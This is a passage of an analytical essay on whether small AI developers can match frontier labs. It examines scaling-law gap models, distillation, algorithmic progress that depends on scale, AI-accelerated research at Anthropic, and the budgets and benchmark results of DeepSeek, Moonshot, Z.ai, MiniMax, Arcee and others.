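| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.119 | 1.917 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |

By year ten, the second developer is spending 336,000 times as much as the first for an advantage of less than 0.09. It has almost reached the floor, so spending more would gain it little.

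With these numbers, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. (Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, a summary for MIT's business school, gives roughly five years, which does not match the paper's formula and inputs.) Using an older scaling law with a smaller exponent moves the peak to about ten years.

The gap in loss peaks at the same time whatever the starting budget, so a company that froze its spending at today's frontier level would lose ground for more than three years before it began to recover. Its delay in matching the leader's earlier results would keep growing even after that. The fixed-budget developer reaches the leader's year-five loss in about year ten, and the leader's year-ten loss in about year nineteen. The gap in loss closes only because later improvements are so small. The argument is therefore encouraging for a team that only wants to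 match an old frontier, but it gives no reason to expect a team with a fixed budget to lead.

It is also unclear how much a small gap in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and again found a gap that opened and then closed. The gap lasted longer when a task required several correct answers in a row. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models was better. For the gaps in the table, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak and about 30 in year ten, so the models become harder to tell apart but can still be distinguished within a sentence or two.

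*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, is more cautious. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of exam questions a model gets right. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

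The length of task that a model can finish is one such measure. If each step carries the same small risk of failure, then:

longest task ≈ −ln(required success rate) ÷ error rate per step

Suppose a leader's model fails on 0.1% of steps and a small team's model fails on 0.2%. Hardly any user would notice the difference on a single step. But if the user wants a 50% chance of finishing the whole task, the leader's model can manage about 690 steps and the small team's only about 350. As long as the leader's error rate is half the small team's, its model can manage about twice as many steps, however good both models become.

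Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to catch up in some uses but not others. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power no longer helps a program beat people, though it still helps it beat other programs. Long software projects look more like contests between programs, as does any market where customers buy only the best model. That is bad for small developers, because such work probably accounts for much of what the leaders earn.

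The Meek Models theory has had only a weak test against real data. Among models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on a harder version of MMLU had narrowed quickly. Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a rough proxy for training budget, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their theory applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let an AI model go beyond predicting human text. Finally, they assume that better algorithms help every developer equally, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt.

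### Learning from the leaders

A small team can build on others' discoveries by reading papers, hiring people from the leading companies, starting from an open-weight model, or training on the outputs of a stronger one. Knowing that something works also helps, because the team can keep trying without worrying that the idea is impossible.

The best example comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but described only its general design, not the exact architecture or training methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts how a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team trained its system, RoseTTAFold, on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, which would cost less than $90,000 even at $2 per chip-hour. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with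 about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute.

A capable team can work out a great deal from a rough description. But the copy of AlphaFold 2 was clearly worse than the original, and the original took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which is tiny by today's standards. A university could afford to repeat that training. With an equally good description of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the university would still lack the chips to train it.

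Reasoning models are a closer comparison because they are general-purpose. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's very rough guess for OpenAI's o1. However, DeepSeek had o1 as a working example to aim for.

Large companies also benefit from published papers and staff moves. OpenAI and DeepSeek can read each other's publications equally easily. Researchers leave large developers for small ones, but the large ones can usually pay more to bring them back. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying also takes time. A team that learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival's model launched would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival kept working.

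Distillation favours small teams more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It can also be very cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $1,500 at the central rates. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%.

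The $1,500 figure leaves out what DeepSeek had already spent on R1 and Alibaba on the Qwen base model. But a small team that starts from free open weights does not have to pay those costs again, and this is probably the optimists' best practical argument.

Distillation saves less when a model has to be good at everything. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. As evidence, Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Very small student models also lose much of the teacher's ability. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on GPQA after distillation from R1.

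Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, perhaps 100 billion tokens. The leaders can make this kind of distillation harder by releasing their strongest models only to selected customers or keeping them for their own staff, so that everyone else has to learn from older models.

Distillation also cannot begin until the teacher model exists. A small team could improve its copy with reinforcement learning, and a good enough method might take the copy past the original. But the team would then need its own training tasks, experiments and chips, which make up most of the costs it had hoped to avoid. Overall, Epoch AI thinks companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference, although a major breakthrough might change that.

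### A new method that needs little compute

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that large language models will never match the full range of human abilities, but that a different kind of AI eventually will. He thinks a small group could make the breakthrough that leads to it, and he expects the new systems to be extremely dangerous.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. It learns language, science and engineering with far less training data than a language model, and it uses one basic design for all of them. The instructions for building a brain must fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change the design after humans split from chimpanzees. Evolution also did not prepare the brain for rockets or computers, since early humans had no need for them. Byrnes concludes that a relatively simple learning algorithm, mostly in the cortex, accounts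 for human intelligence, and that researchers have not found it yet.

He expects a computer version to be cheap. He guesses that training a system to human level will take about a thousandth of the compute used for leading language models in 2022, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that would cost around $37,000 at the central rates. He thinks that once an early version did something impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI that can work things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field) would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. Ten people could do that much work in three years.

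One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but he says it does happen, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. He also notes that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

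Another objection is that language models will find the new method before people do. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects them to remain useful tools, much like programming software, rather than become researchers in their own right. He also says he is not sure he cares who makes the discovery, since the danger is the same either way. But if he is wrong about the models, large developers have a better chance of getting there first, since they can run far more of them than a small team can.

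Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the most detailed reply in the comments. He expects the first version of the new method to be inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, so it would first work in a large data centre. He thinks developers would probably also combine it with language models. He therefore expects someone with a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt also doubts that a simple algorithm is necessarily quick to develop. He notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they still took many years of research.

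Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps and keeps those that help. If the brain's algorithm has many parts, each was probably useful when it appeared, so a partial copy should be useful too. Byrnes answered that a partial copy might work and still do nothing that language models cannot already do, so few people would pay attention until it was nearly finished. This seems a fair answer to the point about evolution, but it does not explain why the last steps should take little time or money. If several hard discoveries remained after the first impressive result, a small team would need both to make them, and it would have lost the advantage of being ignored.

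The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm will run well on ordinary chips, which move data very differently from a brain, or that anyone will find it soon. Byrnes himself guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years and stressed that nobody knows.

Even if a small team did find it, the team might not stay in front, because Nesov's argument about copying would apply as soon as the idea got out. Byrnes thinks the step from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence could take anywhere from almost no time to two years. Rivals would have plenty of time to copy the idea if the step took two years, but no chance if it took almost no time.

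## Whether better methods favour small or large developers

Optimists point out that a better training method makes last year's best model cheaper to copy, while sceptics point out that it also lets the richest developer build an even better model with the money it already has. Small developers get closer to the frontier only if they gain more from new methods than large developers do, or if large developers run out of useful improvements to make.

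### Access and performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe both effects with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Either improvement also increases the performance that any given budget can buy, including the largest budget, which they call the performance effect.

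Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion a year on training and a small one spends $10 million. Both learn of every improvement at once, and each year a dollar buys three times as much effective compute (operations, adjusted for how well the developer uses them). The small developer can match the large one's current model once a dollar buys 100 times as much as it does today:

delay = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

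At threefold growth a year, that takes 4.2 years. By then the large developer's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, so it still has 100 times as much as the small developer. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Yearly gain in effective compute: large developer | Yearly gain: small developer | Gap after two years | Delay in matching a model from today | Delay in matching a model from two years' time |
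|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 100-fold | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 100-fold | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 900-fold | 4.2 years | 6.2 years |

In the second row, the delay halves although the gap in compute stays the same. This happens whenever progress speeds up for everyone. The small developer matches any particular model sooner, but the large one needs only half the time to build the same lead. A shrinking delay in months is therefore weak evidence that small developers are catching up.

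The third row shows a large developer that triples its budget every year, or one that finds an extra threefold gain every year and keeps it secret. Of the three rows, this one looks closest to recent history. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders both raise their spending and keep discoveries to themselves. They report that large developers doubled their spending on training compute every two years, more slowly than in the table. OpenAI's costs rose faster, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly as much as $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The company published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

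A hundredfold gap is also far too large for a developer that wants to stay near the frontier. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need a 10,000-fold yearly gain to be six months behind. With a quarter of the budget, it would need a 16-fold gain, which is MIRI's median estimate for catching up.

Like Fogelson and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues think a lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling and more in direct contests, such as trading or litigation. They expect smaller companies to specialise in areas where the leaders compete less. They note that a leader can eliminate the delay before others can match its model by publishing the model's parameters.

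### Improvements that need scale

The table's first two rows assume that a new method saves every developer the same share of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that this was not true of the most important methods.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" investigates which improvements account for a much-cited estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the older design that Transformers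 replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of 2023 models, they estimated that the switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain. A later correction to how developers split compute between parameters and data, whose benefit also grows with scale, added a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else added only 2.6-fold.

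The total is about 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold that cheaper hardware would bring over ten years.

The large numbers are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the figure of 352 considerably. The experiments also did not cover changes to training data or methods from after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The basic pattern seems more secure than the exact figures, because the Transformer's advantage was already growing within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

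*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes slightly different numbers from an earlier version of the paper. In that version, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. Two developers training at those two levels start with a 100-fold gap in compute. If both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the gap grows to about 470-fold, measured in the compute an LSTM would need.

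Everyone has now switched to Transformers, so the switch gives large developers no new advantage. But it affects how fast a small developer should expect to catch up. According to Forethought, the earlier version put the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for one that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Those gains work out to about 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. As a rough guide, a hundredfold gap takes 3.7 years to close at the higher rate and 7.3 years at the lower one. Even the lower rate is too high for a developer that already uses Transformers, since most of the 155-fold gain came from adopting them.

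It is less clear whether newer methods also need scale. One example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Those studies disagree considerably about its size, with one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

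Reinforcement learning probably needs scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Small models also seem to stop improving earlier than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. No one has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for Transformers.

At least one method, filtering out poor training data, may favour small developers. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but does harm when compute is plentiful, so a developer with enough compute would do best to filter nothing.

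### Gains from data and engineering

Better learning algorithms are only part of what people call algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes separates them from methods for handling long texts, hardware-specific engineering, better data, and new kinds of training that can't sensibly be measured as a saving in compute. Excluding the Transformer itself, he guesses that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, better learning algorithms alone would take more than 17 years to close a hundredfold gap.

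Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a program that trains a small language model to match GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could come from a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes stresses that he is no expert in training language models. If they are about right, better data has helped small developers more than better algorithms have.

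Nanochat trains on a public collection of educational web pages, which any small team can use. The leading companies also spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts, which they keep private. Better data therefore helps a small team match an old model cheaply, but probably helps the leaders more at the frontier.

Engineering may be the one area where size is a disadvantage. Adding chips creates new problems in connecting them, and a developer can work hard on these just to restore its previous utilisation. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, utilisation falls from 60% to 40% after a developer buys more chips, and clever programming brings it back to 60%. A team with a few hundred chips avoids much of that work.

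### The cost of inventing a method

A small team might also discover the next important method itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing such discoveries have taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he recorded the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the hardware capacity, meaning the combined speed of the chips.

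The two measures can differ greatly. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which would cost around $75 at the central rates used earlier for a final training run. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, took negligible FLOP but required roughly the capacity of 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations used negligible FLOP, mostly because they made the same calculation faster and so needed no full training run to show that they worked.

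Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a legal cap on computing. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The results also favour small teams, since renting eight H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs under $400 a day.

The compute requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At the central rates, one successful idea would then cost almost $2 million, so a well-funded start-up could still afford several.

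Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also cover only published pretraining methods in open models. But the figures may exceed the minimum compute needed, because researchers with less compute might have reached the same result with smaller experiments.

A small team's most serious limitation is probably its lack of large-scale tests. The Transformer was cheap to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with compute can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Some methods might even improve large models while making small ones worse. A team with eight chips could invent such a method and then discard it. Forethought argues that a developer with more compute would see a larger benefit and need less judgement to recognise it. Small teams can probably still produce important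 ideas, but large developers are better placed to find out which ones matter.

### When AI does the research

If AI agents do most of the coding and experiments, a company with 300 employees could do as much research as one with 3,000. But it would need chips both to run the agents and to test their ideas.

A formula shows how this could work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

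software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a large developer has ten times the staff of a small one and 100 times the research compute.

| Who does the research | Labour ratio | Compute ratio | Large developer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 100 | 28-fold |
| AI agents, equally many at both | 1 | 100 | 8-fold |
| AI agents, in proportion to each developer's compute | 100 | 100 | 100-fold |

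The small headcount stops mattering in the last two rows, but the small developer is better off only if it can get as much AI labour as its rival, which seems unlikely. It must pay to rent agents, and the leading companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them. The 100-fold figure may still be too high, because a hundred times as many agents will probably not do a hundred times as much useful work. The exponents are also assumptions rather than measurements.

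The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had staff at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

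The benchmark evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

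Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. They also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The doubling is a serious estimate from people with unusual access, but the 80% is closer to expert opinion than to a published result.

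Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, rivals could use its methods, and secrecy helps keep them behind. That fits the case in which the large developer gains ninefold a year and the small one threefold. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had commercial reasons to guard its methods.

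Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Training compute also contributes to better models, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for software, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

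Other evidence points the same way, though less clearly. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calculates that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as fast, if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

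The tenfold speed-up Cotra describes would greatly help small teams if they could get it too. She compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve. But Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. In his formula, ten times the labour speeds up software progress 3.5-fold if compute stays the same, and tenfold if compute rises as well. A small team that gets AI agents without more compute would get the smaller speed-up.

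Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That doesn't fully answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about compute for experiments. METR also studied only one developer, a very large one. Without a similar study of a small developer, nobody knows whether agents give a team of 200 the same boost.

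### What would settle the question

A large developer could answer part of this question by training one series of models with its current methods and another with its methods from two years ago, at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and testing them all on long practical tasks. At the central rates, the final runs would cost about $42 million. If the current methods saved the same multiple of compute at every size, small developers would gain as much from them as large ones. If the multiple kept growing with size, the sceptics would be right that new methods favour whoever has the most chips. Anthropic may already have much of this data but has not published it.

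The experiment would not show whether small teams can obtain the methods or develop their own. The most convincing evidence of that would be a developer with about 1% of the leader's research compute releasing a model that matched the best one available that day, without distilling a stronger model, and then doing the same with its next model. The first success could come from one good idea that larger rivals soon copied, but a second would be much harder for sceptics to explain.

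## What small teams have built

No small developer has yet matched the best available model using only about 1% of the leader's research compute. But several have come within months of the frontier, and one has ranked first in a particular kind of work. How close each came depended a lot on how much money it had and whose models, chips and data it could use.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

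DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also owns the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, is still the usual example of a cheap frontier model. Its technical report lists about 200 contributors and gives the cost as $5.576 million, which the company calculated by counting the hours its H800 chips spent on the final run and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of the final run | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
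|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would cost $6.2 million at the central rates.

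The technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. The run used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each. High-Flyer had bought many more, and SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the total bill for servers was well over $1 billion.

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. Training R1 cost only about $294,000, according to 虎嗅's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. That figure covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model and comes on top of the $5.6 million for V3 itself. Both figures seem accurate for what they measure, but $6 million would not have been enough to start DeepSeek.

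### DeepSeek since then

DeepSeek's models have remained cheap to train but have rarely been as close to the frontier as R1 was. V3.2, released in December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or $8 million at the central rates. It scores 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026.

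Liang used to insist that money was not DeepSeek's problem. High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's research, reportedly earned about 5 billion yuan ($700 million) a year. But in 2026, DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding round (Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang contributed about two fifths of the money, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. In October, DeepSeek was reportedly raising another 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) (宋 (2026), in *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资*, citing Bloomberg).

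One reason for the change was that larger companies had begun to offer DeepSeek's main researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and DeepSeek had no well-developed share scheme to keep them. The other was the need for computing power. 智东西's *估值4814亿！曝DeepSeek启动第二轮融资，V4正式版要来了* (2026) describes plans for a gigawatt data centre, work on DeepSeek's own chip, and a recruitment drive to at least double every department.

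虎嗅 also puts a single training run for V4 at more than $500 million but gives no source. At the central rates, that sum would buy about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The figure is hard to believe unless it includes the cost of moving DeepSeek's software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

DeepSeek, the best-known low-cost developer, is now trying to raise more than $20 billion. Sceptics can fairly point to this, but much of the new computing power will probably serve customers. DeepSeek's sales have reached a rate of $1 billion a year, and it is building agents, which use far more computing per task than a chatbot does. The fundraising is therefore better evidence of the cost of running a large AI business than of training a model.

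### Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, has come closest to the frontier of the three. It reportedly had about 300 employees in late 2025. In January 2026 it had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, most of it intended for computing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors valued the company at $4.3 billion at the time. By July it was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*.

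Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the American lead as gone, which was nearly true on some tests. K3 came first in a ranking of web-page coding based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. If the points work like chess ratings, people would prefer K3's work over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, though it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

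American models still had a large lead in other areas. K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%. British and American government testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

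In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall and probably six. He thought its post-training was closer to the frontier than its pretraining. That fits with Moonshot AI's October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with substantially more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

The extra training helped much more with practical tasks than with science. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work done through typed commands, the score rose from 13% to 67%, but on a set of physics research problems it rose only from 23% to 25% (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

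By December 4, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Moonshot had gained 11 points in the three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. It had 883 employees in mid-2025, according to its listing documents, so it is not really a small team. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public to about $65 billion by July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at the time and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

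MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, according to its listing documents. It put the cost of reinforcement learning for its M1 model at about $535,000, which, like the R1 figure, excludes the cost of the model it started from. MiniMax has recently competed more on price than on capability. It advertised its October 2026 model, M3.1 Flash, as nearly three times as fast as before and 70% cheaper to use. It was also developing a much larger model, with 2.7 trillion parameters, according to Entrepreneur's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 Raises Stakes in China’s Open-Weight AI Race*.

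These companies had far less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, by Epoch AI's figures. But Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It is unclear how much worse their models would be without this help.

### Lean teams in the West

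Western teams with little money have fallen further behind. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimates that leading in open models takes clusters of at least 10,000 chips as good as the H100. Renting one 10,000-chip cluster at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $175 million a year. The campaign's supporters include the heads of Ai2 and Prime Intellect, who would gain if funders accepted this estimate, but their labs' results are consistent with it.

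Ai2 is a nonprofit institute in Seattle that publishes its training data and code along with its models. It trained Olmo 3 32B Think, released in November 2025, on 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The ATOM Project calls it the best fully open language model ever made. But Ai2 mainly compared it with other open models of its size, and one of these, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was still slightly ahead despite being seven months older. Olmo 3 was probably about a year behind the best closed models.

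Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 employees, is a stronger case. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. By the company's account, Trinity Large and three smaller models cost $20 million in total. That figure includes salaries and data, which makes it much more useful than DeepSeek's to anyone who wants to start a laboratory.

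Training Arcee's Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the same month. In Arcee's tests, it performed close to open models from the spring and summer of 2025, which were behind the best closed models. So a team of 30 with $20 million can produce a respectable large model, but it will probably be about a year behind the frontier.

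Prime Intellect, which supplied Arcee's chips, has tried to avoid big clusters. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1 on machines spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/350 of GPT-4's compute. The company compared the model with others from 2022 and 2023. A year later, it trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips in a single cluster, starting from one of Z.ai's open-weight models.

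Developers can train a frontier model across several sites if the connections between them are fast enough. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in more than one data centre, over its own network. This approach does not help a small team that has to link scattered machines over the public internet.

### New laboratories with famous founders

Well-known researchers can raise money much faster than Arcee could. They have been slower to produce models.

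Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* notes that the company raised more than $1 billion, and by spring 2025 the total was about $3 billion. The company had a few dozen employees at most and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever took over. The company had not released a model to the public by the end of 2025.

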